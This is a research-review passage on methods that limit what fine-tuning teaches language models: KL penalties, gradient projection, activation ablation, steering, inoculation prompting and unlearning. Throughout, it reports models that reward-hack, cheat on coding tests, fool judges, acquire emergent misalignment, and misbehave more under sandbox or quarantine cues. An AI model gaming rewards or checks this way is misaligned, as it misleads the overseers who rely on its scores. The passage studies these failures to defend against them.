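So far the hack has had a fixed reward. A learned reward model can make errors of many sizes, and Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) asked in *Catastrophic Goodhart* what happens if a few are enormous. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

Their result depends on how quickly extreme rewards become rare. Let F(t) be the probability that an answer from the starting model gets a reward above t. In a heavy-tailed distribution, F(t) eventually falls more slowly than any exponential function. In a light-tailed one, such as the normal distribution, it falls at least exponentially fast.

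To exploit a heavy tail, choose a large threshold t and raise the combined probability of all answers with rewards above t to c/t, for some constant c. Each of these answers scores more than t, so the average reward rises by roughly c or more. When t is large, the cost is about:

(c/t) · log((c/t)/F(t))

The table gives the KL divergence that results from raising the average reward by at least about 10 for two example distributions. F(t) is 1/t³ for the heavy-tailed distribution and e⁻ᵗ for the light-tailed one.

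| Threshold t | Share of answers above t after training | Cost with the heavy tail | Cost with the light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 nats | 9.7 nats |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 nats | 9.9 nats |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.02 nats | 10.0 nats |

With the heavy tail, the model can get the same gain for less and less KL by shifting towards rarer and more extreme answers. Since c can be any number, some policies have arbitrarily high proxy reward with KL arbitrarily close to zero. If the true value of answers is light-tailed, a policy that close to the starting model can't have a much higher true value, so nearly all of the gain is error. In the last row, the trained model gives one of these extreme answers only once in 1,000 times, so a developer who read 100 of its answers would probably see nothing wrong.

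Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error is light-tailed and independent of true value, weakening the penalty raises true value without limit, provided that true value itself has no upper limit. This can fail without independence. They describe a case where the reward model makes errors only on mediocre answers, but these errors are large enough that the highest scores go to mediocre answers. Selecting for a high score then brings no improvement, even though the errors are light-tailed and average zero.

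To see which case applies in practice, they examined two open reward models. On 16,000 answers written by Llama 7B-chat, one model's rewards were approximately normal. On random text, the other model's rewards looked normal, while the first model's result was ambiguous. They also searched directly for text with very high rewards, but the text they found was so improbable that using it in 1% of answers would produce a KL divergence of 13 nats and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. These reward models don't seem to allow the reward gains at low KL divergence that the theorem describes, though the search covered only a tiny part of the possible text.

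The theorem shows that a bad policy exists at low KL, but not that training will find it. Kwa and colleagues think the reward and the KL are more likely to both keep growing, which might allow real improvement. They are more pessimistic about holding KL at a fixed level, because a model that can't move further from its starting point gains more reward by making its hacks more extreme than by improving its other answers.

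A developer can rule out this failure by capping the reward. The coding reward, for example, never exceeds 3.5. But the hack in the worked case needed an advantage of only 3, so a cap doesn't prevent ordinary hacking, which is the more pressing problem for coding tasks.

### A starting model that is unsure what people would do

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that staying close to a pretrained language model doesn't guarantee staying close to what people would do. Their reason is that, although the pretrained model imitates human writing, an imitator that is properly uncertain gives some probability to things that people would never do.

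Suppose people never take some action, but the imitator is unsure and gives it a probability of 0.001. The imitator is still very accurate, since the divergence from people to the imitator is only 0.001 nats. A trained model that matches the imitator exactly also takes the action once in 1,000 times. Its KL penalty is zero, but the divergence from the model to people is infinite. If training made the action certain, the divergence from the model to the imitator would still be only 6.9 nats.

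Their main theorem suggests that this uncertainty is hard to remove. It concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator that considers every computable explanation of human behaviour and gives simpler ones more weight. The proof goes roughly as follows:

1. Take any explanation of how people behave, and pick a simple event that has never happened.
2. Write a second explanation that makes the same predictions until the event happens, and afterwards predicts behaviour that earns close to the maximum reward.
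3. The second explanation needs a slightly longer program. If it takes Δ extra bits, the imitator gives it 2^−Δ times as much weight as the first.
4. The data can't change this ratio, because the event has never happened and both explanations have made identical predictions.

A model that waits for the event and then maximises reward therefore incurs a total KL penalty of at most about Δ bits from then on. If Δ is 20, that is 13.9 nats, however well the people in the data behaved. More data helps only by including simple events that hadn't happened before, and Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest remaining event grows extremely slowly.

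The argument depends on strong assumptions. Nobody can build this ideal imitator, and a language model trained by gradient descent may give strange behaviour a lower or higher probability than the imitator would. The trained model must also be able to work out a strategy that earns close to the maximum reward. The theorem is a reason for caution about very capable systems, but it is little help in estimating how much KL divergence a present-day coding model needs to cheat.

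Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument with Mixtral, an open language model. An agent played a teacher in a written conversation, while the unmodified Mixtral played the student. The reward was higher when the student's replies sounded more positive. They gave the agent a strict KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for each 256-token conversation, instead of a penalty.

With 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then tended to say nothing too, and each empty reply earned a neutral score of 0.5. The agent used most of its budget on the first few silences. After that, the base model also predicted more silence, so continuing used very little of the budget. With 10 nats, the agent did this only part of the time. GPT-3.5 judged the base model's teaching better in 85% of comparisons with the 10-nat agent and in 89% of comparisons with the 20-nat agent.

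A low average divergence per token can still allow a large change in behaviour, because a model can diverge once in a way that affects everything it does afterwards. A budget of 10 nats over 256 tokens averages less than 0.04 nats per token, but when the researchers made the conversations longer and kept the total budget the same, silence became no less common, and with 20 nats it became more common. A developer should therefore look at the total divergence over a whole task.

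The experiment supports the claim that a model can incur only a small KL penalty when it switches to simple behaviour that people would rarely show. It doesn't support the broader claim that reward-maximising strategies are generally simple, because silence is simple for reasons unrelated to this reward. There were also only seven training runs, and the researchers discarded one because the agent had learned too little.

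They propose comparing the trained model with a pessimistic imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible explanation gives it. If three explanations give an action probabilities of 0.001, 0.0001 and 0, their equally weighted average is about 0.0004, and a model that always takes the action has a KL divergence of 7.9 nats from that average. The pessimistic imitator gives the action a probability of 0, so the divergence is infinite. When the explanations disagree too much, the system asks a person for help. This would solve the problem in theory if the true explanation were among the plausible ones, but nobody yet knows how to build a practical version for language models.

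### KL penalties in practice

The best-known early experiments come from OpenAI. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model in place of human judges, trained smaller reward models to imitate it, and then optimised language models against the smaller ones. As the language model moved further from its starting point, the large model's score first rose and then fell. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that the score under reinforcement learning followed:

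R(d) = d · (a − b · log d)

Here a and b are constants fitted to the results, and b was smaller for larger imitating reward models. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that later work found a similar rise and fall in methods that use no separate reward model.

Adding a KL penalty didn't change the large model's score at any given distance from the starting model. The penalty only made training settle earlier, and a developer could have had the same benefit by stopping sooner. Gao and colleagues warned that this result might depend heavily on their training settings.

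*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports a similar failure with newer models. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B against a language-model judge with KL weights from 0.001 to 0.1, and evaluation with a stronger judge showed similar reward hacking at every weight. This isn't surprising if hacks scored at least a point higher than other responses, because even at the highest weight, a one-point advantage multiplies the odds of a hack by about 22,000.

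In other experiments the penalty clearly helped. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained a small Qwen model on school mathematics, with another small model as the judge. Without a penalty, the model learned to fool the judge and its true accuracy fell from 37.5% to 1.9%. With a KL penalty, its accuracy rose to 55.5%. When a program checked the answers instead, the penalty brought no benefit, and it lowered the accuracy of an even smaller model from 52% to 44%. Partly because of such drawbacks, some developers now leave the penalty out when a program can check the answers.

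Ackermann and colleagues did better with a method that steers training away from points where small changes to the model sharply change the reward, on the theory that hacks often lie there. It raised accuracy to 67.8% with the same judge. The method could still favour a wrong answer that scores well across a broad range of changes to the model, although they didn't observe this.

They also tested replacing the reference model with the current model at intervals. In theory, i such rounds, each trained to its optimum, give the same result as one round with the penalty divided by i. In the worked case with β = 1, three rounds would raise hacking from 2% to about 89%. In their summarisation experiments, however, resetting the reference gave better results than a fixed penalty for three of the four models. For one of those three, they tried a range of fixed penalties, and none did as well as resetting.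 They attribute this to the path training takes. The optimum is therefore an unreliable guide to what limited training produces.

Another example comes from *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which repeated the Qwen3-4B loophole task with an ordinary KL penalty at a weight of 0.05. The model that scored best on reward minus this penalty would cheat almost every time on a problem it couldn't solve, but the trained model never cheated. Presumably, the penalty held the model near its starting point, where cheats were too rare for training to reinforce many of them, so training stopped far from the optimum. The model also learned little about coding. It solved 40.7% of the problems, compared with 38.0% before training and 45.4% after training without a penalty, though these differences are uncertain because results varied between runs.

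With a weaker KL penalty or harder problems, a model can still learn the hack, and its written reasoning can also become less faithful. Researchers at UK AISI found both effects when they trained models with a small KL penalty on coding problems that the models almost never solved honestly.

### Changing what the penalty compares

An ordinary KL penalty compares the actions that two models choose, but small changes in action can lead to very different situations. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives the example of a program that controls insulin for simulated diabetic patients, with a reward based on the cost of insulin instead of the patients' health. The trained program gave only slightly less insulin at each step than the original, so their actions looked similar, but over time the patients' glucose went far outside the healthy range.

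They therefore penalise differences in how often the two programs visit each situation. They also replace KL with the chi-squared divergence, which penalises very rare behaviour much more heavily. It is the average of π/π₀ under the trained model, minus 1, so the penalty for making a behaviour of starting probability p certain is 1/p − 1. For the hack in the worked case, that is 999, compared with 6.9 under KL.

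This measure allows a guarantee. Let ρ be the correlation between the proxy reward and the true reward under the original program, and let G be the gain in proxy reward. If we measure both rewards in standard deviations, the gain in true reward is at least:

(1/ρ) · (G − √((1 − ρ²) · χ²))

With ρ = 0.8 and G = 1, a divergence of 1 guarantees a true gain of at least 0.5, but at a divergence of 4 the formula allows a loss of 0.25. The developer also has to estimate the correlation, which is difficult if nobody can measure the true reward.

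In the insulin simulation, the original program scored −72.6 on true reward (in thousands), and training on the proxy without a penalty reduced this to −599. The best KL penalty on actions gave −73.4, no better than the original program. The best penalty on visits gave −47.6, close to the −43.4 from training on the true reward.

For a chatbot that gives a single answer, the two kinds of comparison are the same, so only the change to chi-squared can help. Laidlaw and colleagues found that this change raised the score slightly, from 16.81 to 16.94, compared with 16.37 for the original model. They expect penalties on visits to matter more for language models that act over many steps. A chi-squared penalty still depends on how improbable a behaviour is under the original model, so harmful behaviour that is common in that model still gets only a small penalty.

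Two recent methods apply the KL penalty to something other than the model's answers. A language model calculates probabilities for the next token even while it reads a prompt, though these normally go unused. *Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations* (ICML 2026) penalises changes in those probabilities. On three tasks, hacking stayed under 3%, compared with up to 100% under ordinary training, and true accuracy was as good or better.

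This penalty can't work by penalising hacks directly, since a hack in the answer incurs no penalty. The researchers think models learn to hack partly by changing how they represent the task as they read it. When they copied activations for the prompt from one model to another, they could transfer or reduce reward hacking. If they are right, the penalty blocks an early step that training would otherwise use to reach the hack.

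Zhao and colleagues instead train the model under a prompt that tells it to act as a programmer, and penalise changes in how it answers without special instructions. On the Qwen3-4B task, the cheating rate stayed at or below 0.2% under every prompt they tested, including the training prompt, compared with 42–55% after ordinary training. The model solved 44.2% of the problems under the training prompt, so it seems to have kept most of the gain that the ordinary KL penalty prevented. They suggest that the penalty discourages cheating in general, so the model tries fewer cheats that reinforcement learning could reward.

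Their other experiments show how training can get round such a penalty. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on worked examples of reward hacking under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant". Without the penalty, the model hacked about 69% of the time under both that prompt and others. With the penalty, the hacking rate fell to 11% under other prompts but was 74% under the training prompt. Training on the examples directly encouraged hacking, and the model learned to do it in the one context where the penalty didn't apply.

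## Do blocked gradients and removed directions hold during fine-tuning?

A KL penalty discourages change in general, but a developer who knows which trait the model will learn from the data can use more targeted methods. Gradient projection and concept ablation block the trait's direction inside the model. Preventative steering and inoculation prompting supply the trait from outside during training, so that the weights don't need to change to produce it. Most tests of these methods use supervised fine-tuning, and many concern emergent misalignment (broad misbehaviour after narrow training).

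### Projecting a direction out of the gradient

Gradient projection replaces each gradient g with g' = g − (g · v)v, where v is a unit vector in the unwanted direction. Suppose a model has two weights, g is (3, 1) and v is (0.6, 0.8). Then g · v is 2.6, the removed part is (1.56, 2.08), and g' is (1.44, −1.08).

A small step against the original gradient lowers the loss at a rate of 10, the squared length of g. A step against g' lowers it at a rate of 3.24, so training continues at about a third of the original speed. Training stops only if the whole gradient lies along v, which is unlikely in a model with billions of weights.

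The optimiser can also move the model along v even when the gradient is blocked in that direction. On its first step, Adam, a common optimiser, moves every weight by the same amount and uses only the sign of each gradient entry. The signs of g' are (+, −), so the model moves 0.2 along v for every unit that each weight moves. A developer can prevent this by projecting the final update instead of the gradient.

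The activation along v can also change through updates to earlier layers, which are harder to block. Suppose a layer multiplies its input h by a matrix W and adds the result to the model's activations. It writes (v · W)h along v. Projection keeps v · W fixed, but earlier layers can still change h. If v · W is 0.5 and h grows from 1 to 3, the layer writes three times as much along v without any forbidden update to W.

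Goodfire gave no experiment to support its claim that training will eventually get around projection. The closest published test is in Nadaf's *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026). Before any harmful fine-tuning, Nadaf ran Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on identical answers under two prompts, one describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and the other as carefully cautious. The differences in activations gave a small set of directions, which Nadaf calls a persona subspace.

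Projecting the directions out of the weight gradient had almost no effect on misalignment. After fine-tuning on narrow bad advice, 26.6% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned with projection, compared with 26.7% without it. The model learned the narrow behaviour nearly as well with projection, scoring 0.82 instead of 0.90.

This agrees with Goodfire's conclusion but doesn't confirm its explanation. If training had bypassed the projection, we would expect the projection to give some protection at first and then lose its effect, but Nadaf doesn't report results over time. The projection may instead never have removed the changes that cause misalignment. In three published models with emergent misalignment, the persona directions accounted for only about 0.3% of the total weight change, so removing them would leave almost the whole update in place.

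Nadaf also tried eight weight directions derived from the actual updates of misaligned models. Preventing fine-tuning from changing the weights along these directions reduced the model's preference for misaligned answers by 0.54 on a log-probability scale, compared with 0.15 for random directions. But the share of misaligned answers fell only from 22.6% to 20.9%, and the model lost much of its ability to portray a bad character on request.

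*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) gives a further reason to doubt fixed projections. It argues that fine-tuning on an unrelated task may start at right angles to the directions that affect safety, but will not stay there. For example, if the loss contains the term −ab, there is no gradient on b while a is zero, but one appears as soon as training raises a. Projection at every step would hold b still, but the paper objects that such constraints assume the sensitive directions stay the same throughout training.

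Projection may work better when the data don't reward what it blocks. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) applies it to the alignment tax, the general ability that a model loses during safety training. Examples of refusing harmful requests don't normally reward forgetting mathematics, so training should push less against a block that protects mathematical ability than against one that forbids pirate-speak while the model trains on pirate-speak.

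### Removing a direction from the activations

Concept ablation fine-tuning, introduced by Casademunt and colleagues in 2025, acts on the activations instead. The developer chooses directions for the unwanted concept and, at chosen layers, subtracts the activations' components along them on every training example. The optimiser then updates the weights while the model can't use those directions at those layers. After training, the developer stops subtracting the components.

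Removing directions during fine-tuning leaves the optimiser with the whole task to learn but fewer ways to learn it. No gradient flows through the removed directions, so the weights that write along them change little. If the model used those directions before fine-tuning, it uses them again once the developer restores them.

Nadaf says Casademunt and colleagues reduced misalignment roughly tenfold, but notes that they needed a finished misaligned model to find the directions. Nadaf instead removed the persona subspace, which had been found beforehand. Broad misalignment fell from 27.7% to 0.0%, with no misaligned answers in any of 83 groups of test questions, whereas removing a random subspace of the same size left it at 27.5%. The misalignment didn't return in a second pass through the data.

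Nadaf also removed the same subspace only while an already misaligned model was generating answers, and misalignment fell by just 36%. The subspace seems necessary for the trait to form, but once the trait has formed the model can also express it in other ways.

The score for the narrow behaviour, giving bad medical advice, fell from 0.90 to zero. This is a severe loss because the narrow behaviour stands in for the task a developer wants to keep. Nadaf warns that this score comes from the same alignment ratings as the main result, so a model that becomes better behaved everywhere will automatically score zero on it. Nadaf also didn't test whether the model could still portray a bad character.

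Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the claim that models always find a quick way around a removed direction. The data rewarded bad advice throughout training, but the model still hadn't learned to give it by the end. Perhaps the model can't easily replace the persona subspace. Training may also have been too short for a slower workaround to appear.

Softer constraints on the same kind of trait have done worse. Nadaf, Chen and colleagues (2025) penalised activation along a trait's direction, and the model learned to represent the trait along other directions. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) penalised features associated with misalignment, and the misalignment returned during a second pass through the data.

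Fel and colleagues observed a concept move in this way. They trained DINOv2, an image model, on 2,066 pictures in which every waterbird appeared over water and every landbird over land. Ordinary training gave 51.6% accuracy on the hardest combination of bird and background. They then estimated the direction that separates the two backgrounds and penalised the classifier for depending on it.

With a fixed direction, accuracy rose, but the model began encoding the background along a direction the penalty didn't cover. Recomputing the direction every 50 steps tracked this change, and accuracy on the hardest combination rose from about 85% to 95%. The right interval depends on how fast the model learns and how much of the task loss the penalty prevents it from reducing.

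Fel and colleagues tried to remove the background from the activations at the model's ninth layer using LEACE, a method that equalises the average activations for the two backgrounds. A new linear probe could then barely detect the background there, with an AUC of 0.59, but a non-linear probe still had an AUC above 0.98, and linear probes worked again within two layers. The information had moved from the averages into how activations varied together, and later layers could turn it back into a simple direction.

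### Why supplying the trait is different

Chen and colleagues introduced preventative steering in 2025, and *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) describes the procedure. The developer extracts a vector for a trait such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and chooses a coefficient to set its strength. The developer then adds the scaled vector to the model's activations during training and leaves it out when the model is run.

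The two-route model shows why this can succeed where a block fails. Suppose the trait's level is the multiplier on x, the data call for a level of 1, and the model starts with w₁ = 0.2 and w₂ = 0. If the developer supplies an amount s, the error is:

e = w₁ + 0.3w₂ + s − 1

With s = 0.8, the error is zero, so neither weight has a gradient and neither changes. When the developer removes the support, the model returns to 0.2. Blocking w₁ leaves an error that the optimiser can still reduce through w₂. This table gives the trait's level after the developer lifts each intervention, using the same step size of 0.1.

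| Intervention during training | Error at the start | Trait after 50 steps | Trait after long training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.8 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Freeze w₁ | −0.8 | 0.49 | 1.00 |
| Remove w₁'s contribution to the output | −1.0 | 0.56 | 1.20 |
| Supply 0.6 | −0.2 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Supply 0.8 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Supply 1.0 | +0.2 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Subtract 0.5 | −1.3 | 1.50 | 1.50 |

Removing the first route can make the trait stronger in the end, because the second route learns the whole function while the first is missing, and the first then adds its original 0.2 when the developer restores it. If the developer supplies the trait instead, too little support leaves some of the trait for the model to learn, and too much pushes the model below its starting level.

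The last row resembles an experiment that Nadaf cites. Drake and Eberstadt (2026) steered a seven-billion-parameter model away from a misalignment direction during fine-tuning, and misalignment rose from 24% to 51%. Steering with a random vector of the same size lowered misalignment. They attribute the rise to the optimiser compensating for the subtracted direction. They ran each condition only once, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

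Bhalla and colleagues' results suggest that steering towards a trait can work, but steering for a whole training run could also affect the model's other behaviour. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* therefore proposes testing the finished model for the trait, general knowledge and compliance with harmful requests at every steering strength.

### Asking for the trait

Inoculation prompting adds a request for the trait to the training prompts and leaves the answers unchanged. Two groups published the method in October 2025 under the same main title.

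In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When they added "You always speak in Spanish" to the training prompts, the fine-tuned model almost never used Spanish on unrelated questions, but it often wrote in capitals. A request for capitals had the opposite effect. The Spanish prompt also made GPT-4.1 learn to use capitals less strongly, though this didn't happen with Qwen2.5-7B.

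They then tried one prompt, "You are a malicious, evil assistant", on three datasets that cause emergent misalignment: insecure code, reward hacking, and odd tastes in art and music. Broad misalignment fell substantially in all three, while the models kept the narrow behaviour that each dataset taught. On the insecure code, a similarly worded prompt that didn't mention any flaw gave no protection, so changing the prompt between training and testing wasn't enough on its own.

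The other paper, *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025), measured the effect on useful abilities more closely. It also compared the method with ordinary training followed by a safety instruction at test time. Its main results are averages over at least five training runs.

| Model | What the data taught | Effect on the unwanted behaviour | Effect on the task |
|---|---|---|---|
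| Qwen 2 7B base | Code that passes only the visible test | Less cheating | Two of four prompts led to more correct solutions than before training |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | Higher scores for reviews that mention ambience | Much less reliance on this false pattern | The best prompt recovered most of the lost accuracy |
| Gemma 2B Instruct | Agreeing with users about mathematics | Most prompts stating that the user was right reduced agreement with wrong answers | Small loss on the training task |
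| Qwen 2 7B base | Persuasive but toxic replies | Four of five prompts reduced harassment more than a safety instruction did | Slightly more persuasive |

The coding result is striking because every training example was a cheat. Wichers and colleagues think the model could still learn Python syntax and how to follow instructions from those examples. But small changes in the prompt's wording mattered. In the mathematics task, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked well, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made it much less effective.

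They offer an approximate formula for the effect:

change in trait without the prompt = k × (level in the data − level the prompt elicits before training)

Here k measures how much of what the model learns under the prompt carries over to ordinary prompts. Suppose k is 1 and the data show a trait at 90 on a scale of 100. If the prompt already elicits 80, training adds only 10. This is the same result as in the two-route model, where the final level was 1 − s.

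The formula also predicts when inoculation will harm a trait the developer wants. In a test with GPT-4.1 mini, the training data showed both empathy and playfulness, and the prompt asked only for playfulness. The model learned neither trait, presumably because playful answers tend to be empathetic too. A prompt asking for brevity did not stop the model from learning playfulness.

In general, prompts that elicited more of the trait before training protected better, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90. Qwen 2 7B base was an exception. None of the prompts made it cheat before training, but some still protected it. The formula can explain this only if k was small, meaning the model learned to cheat mainly when asked.

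In one possible explanation, training strengthens both a general habit and a habit tied to the prompt. If the model detects the prompt with strength c, the general habit gets 1/(1 + c²) of the learning, which is half when c is 1 and a tenth when c is 3. Unrelated instructions protected much less, so the model must also link cheating more easily to a request for cheating than to an arbitrary sentence.

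This matters because a developer can't always elicit the trait first. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that prompts meant to inoculate against emergent misalignment often failed to elicit either the narrow or the broad bad behaviour, possibly because the model refused. The researchers tried ten rewordings to find a stronger prompt, which asked the model to play a wicked adviser.

Tan and colleagues found more direct evidence that the request supplies the trait. They taught Qwen2.5-7B that a character named Bob speaks Spanish and another named Alice writes in capitals. "You are Bob" then worked about as well as an explicit request for Spanish, but "You are Alice" was weaker than a request for capitals. When they inoculated against Spanish, the probability of ordinary Spanish answers soon levelled off during training, while the probability of capitalised English answers kept rising until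 it was high.

Nadaf found that the first update moved the model less towards broad misalignment with an inoculating prompt than with a scrambled version of it, but didn't train these models to the end. A smaller initial shift doesn't guarantee a better model. In a related comparison, the first update also moved the model less when insecure code was presented as teaching material than when the same code had no such framing, but judges didn't find fewer misaligned answers after training.

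### Does the trait come back?

If the model has tied a trait to the request, the trait can return when a similar request appears. Tan and colleagues found that several system prompts, including a coding prompt they had never used in training, brought out broad misalignment in their inoculated models. Two of the six models that Wichers and colleagues tested became more likely to misbehave when asked to.

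*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) measured this effect with an invented token that marked a "quarantine" environment during training. Without any cue, the model's misalignment was 0.21. Mentioning quarantine in the prompt raised it to 0.51, and mentioning a simulation or sandbox raised it to 0.43 and 0.38. Telling the model it was *not* in such an environment often had a similar effect. The cues didn't raise misalignment without the fine-tuning.

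*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that, in Qwen2.5 models, an inoculated behaviour came back more strongly when a prompt produced activations similar to those during training. Activation similarity predicted the return better than similarity of wording or meaning did. The evidence is correlational and covers two behaviours, but a developer could use activation similarity to choose which prompts to test.

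In preliminary experiments on toxic replies and coding, Wichers and colleagues found that inoculation prevented less of the unwanted behaviour when they trained for more steps. They suspect that training gradually overrides the model's original understanding of the inoculation prompt. The prompt would then produce less of the trait, and training would build more of it into the weights. They suggest mixing in data that preserve the model's ability to follow instructions.

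### Did the data allow another solution?

The difference between these results depends largely on whether the model could fit the training data without the unwanted trait. With the bird pictures it could, because the bird predicted the label as well as the background did. That explains why even a fixed penalty helped while the model's representation of the background moved to a new direction.

*Making Clinical Language Models Auditable* (2026) compared the two situations within one task. The researchers fine-tuned ClinicalBERT, a language model for medical text, while blocking either features related to mortality or the same number of features reflecting artefacts in the records. Blocking the artefacts improved the model's predictions, while blocking the mortality features made them worse. A model still has good evidence without an artefact, but it can't easily replace the information the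 task is about.

Emergent misalignment is a less certain case. Tan and colleagues' inoculated models learned to write insecure code while staying mostly well behaved elsewhere, so a model can learn that dataset without becoming broadly misaligned. After Nadaf removed a model's persona directions, it learned neither the broad trait nor the narrow one. Nadaf suggests that giving reckless advice in one area may be part of the same disposition as the broad trait. If so, removing the directions also prevented the model from learning the narrow trait alone.

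Every answer in the data for Wichers and colleagues' coding experiment was a cheat, so a block would have faced the task's full pressure towards cheating. Inoculation could still help, because it only requires the model to cheat in response to a request to cheat, which leaves its ordinary behaviour mostly unchanged.

### Inoculation in reinforcement learning

The same method was unreliable in the Qwen3-4B coding study. The researchers looked for prompts that presented cheating as acceptable and made the original model cheat more, trained with them, and removed them for testing. In some runs the model then cheated very little, but in others it had learned the cheat almost completely. The prompt that best prevented cheating described the loophole, so the developer had to know about the loophole in advance. That prompt also reduced coding performance the most.

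In supervised fine-tuning, the dataset fixes how often the model sees cheating, but in reinforcement learning, asking the model to cheat produces more cheating to reinforce. Suppose the prompt raises the cheating rate to 10% before training, and the reward then raises it to 100% with the prompt. Under Wichers and colleagues' formula, cheating without the prompt would rise by 9 percentage points if k is 0.1, but by 81 if k is 0.9. Small differences between runs in how closely the model ties cheating to the request could lead to very different results.

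The extra cheats may also be why inoculation preserved less of the model's real performance in *Countdown-Code*, since each one earns a reward without teaching the model to solve the problem.

In a variant called recontextualisation, the developer samples answers under the ordinary prompt and adds the request to cheat only when calculating the update. The model still has to discover the cheat by itself, but when it does, the developer trains on it as if a user had requested it. Tan and colleagues cite Azarbal and colleagues (2025) as finding that this can reduce the exploitation of flawed rewards.

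## Does unlearning remove knowledge or only suppress it?

Steering and inoculation aim to stop a model from learning a trait. Unlearning starts later, when a model already knows something that its developer wants gone, such as hazardous biology. The developer collects a forget set of text on that subject and a retain set of other text, then continues training on a loss with two terms:

loss = α × (loss on the retain set) − (loss on the forget set)

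Because of the minus sign, the loss falls as the forget set becomes harder to predict, and α sets how strongly training protects everything else. This version is called gradient difference. Another common method, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), pushes the activations for forget text towards a random direction and keeps those for retain text close to their original values.

After unlearning, a model usually does badly on the forbidden subject, but this doesn't show whether the knowledge has left the weights. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, concludes that most gradient-based methods only suppress behaviour under ordinary prompts, and that true forgetting in large language models is still an open problem.

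Relearning tests are meant to measure how much knowledge remains after unlearning. They test the durability of unlearning rather than evasion during training, because someone else applies the new optimisation pressure afterwards. But the way the optimiser reduces the forget term affects how much knowledge can be recovered.

### Why the loss can stop too early

Suppose a model's output on one fact is g·u, where u stores the knowledge and g is a gate that lets it through. To push the output to zero, the developer minimises ½(gu)². The gradient is gu² with respect to g and g²u with respect to u. If the model starts at g = 1 and u = 3, these are 9 and 3, so g initially shrinks three times as fast as u.

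With small steps, g² and u² fall by equal amounts, so g² − u² stays at −8. Training ends at g = 0 and u = √8 ≈ 2.83, which removes the output but leaves 94% of the stored value.

The gradient on u depends on g², so it vanishes as the gate closes, falling from 3 to 0.028 by the time g reaches 0.1. Training therefore stops erasing u, which it was meant to erase. The loss measures only the output, and the output really is zero, so no detector has failed.

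If someone later trains this model to output 3 again, the gate reopens quickly because its gradient is proportional to u, which is still large. The model gets within 1% of the target in about 43% as many small steps as a model that starts with an open gate and an empty store (g = 1, u = 0).

The result depends on the starting point. From g = 3 and u = 1, the same loss would empty the store and leave the gate at 2.83. Penalising u directly would also empty the store, but nobody can identify which weights in a language model correspond to u.

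### Facts that return after training on other facts

In an ordinary relearning test, researchers retrain a model on the facts it was supposed to forget. If the model then knows those facts, the retraining may have taught them again rather than revealed that they were never removed. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, avoided this ambiguity by retraining on some of the facts and testing on others.

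The standard for removal is strict. If a model has successfully unlearned whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949, its weights should not be predictably different from what they would have been if the other year were correct. The test needs facts that can't be inferred from one another, so that training on the first four groups teaches the model nothing about the fifth. If the model recovers the fifth group anyway, those facts must still have been in its weights.

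Deeb and Roger tested unlearning on Llama 3 8B with groups of 157 questions. Three of their datasets covered things the model had learned in pretraining, including the dates of twentieth-century events. They tried gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers, each tuned so that accuracy on other material fell by no more than 5%. After retraining, the unlearned models were at least 88% as accurate as the original model given the same retraining.

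Guessing inflates this ratio somewhat. On four-choice questions, scores of 70% and 80% give a ratio of 88%, but only 82% of the accuracy above chance has come back, which is still most of it. Stronger unlearning didn't help much. Even when Deeb and Roger strengthened RMU until accuracy on the retained material fell to 25%, the dates largely came back.

Facts the model had recently learned behaved differently. The researchers fine-tuned Llama on invented people's birthdays and then tried to remove them. With gradient difference and wrong answers, retraining brought back less than 35% of the accuracy. That is close to ignorance, since a model that had never seen the birthdays got up to 31.2% right after the same retraining. With RMU, most of the accuracy returned. The g·u example allows for both outcomes, but nobody has shown that it explains this result. An unlearning method tested only on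 freshly taught facts may therefore look much better than it is.

Deeb and Roger also checked their test on a model where they knew the facts were still present. They taught it birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then unlearned them by training only the second half, so the unlearning could not alter the stored facts. Accuracy fell from 98% to 35%, and retraining on other birthdays brought it back to 83%.

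The test can still miss hidden knowledge. If a method hid each fact in a different part of the model, recovering some facts might not expose the rest. The test also doesn't suit skills such as programming, which don't divide into independent facts.

Later work found that suppressed knowledge can return with even less intervention. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) reversed the suppression without retraining, by steering the model's activations. Training on unrelated material can also bring the content back, which *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) attributes to syntax.

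### Copying the answers into another model

The forget term may just be a crude target, and a developer might do better by training the model to answer exactly as if it had never seen the forbidden data. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) set up a case where this was possible. They trained one small language model on English and Korean and another, the oracle, on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to match the oracle's output probabilities on both languages, until the KL divergence between the two models' outputs was close to zero.

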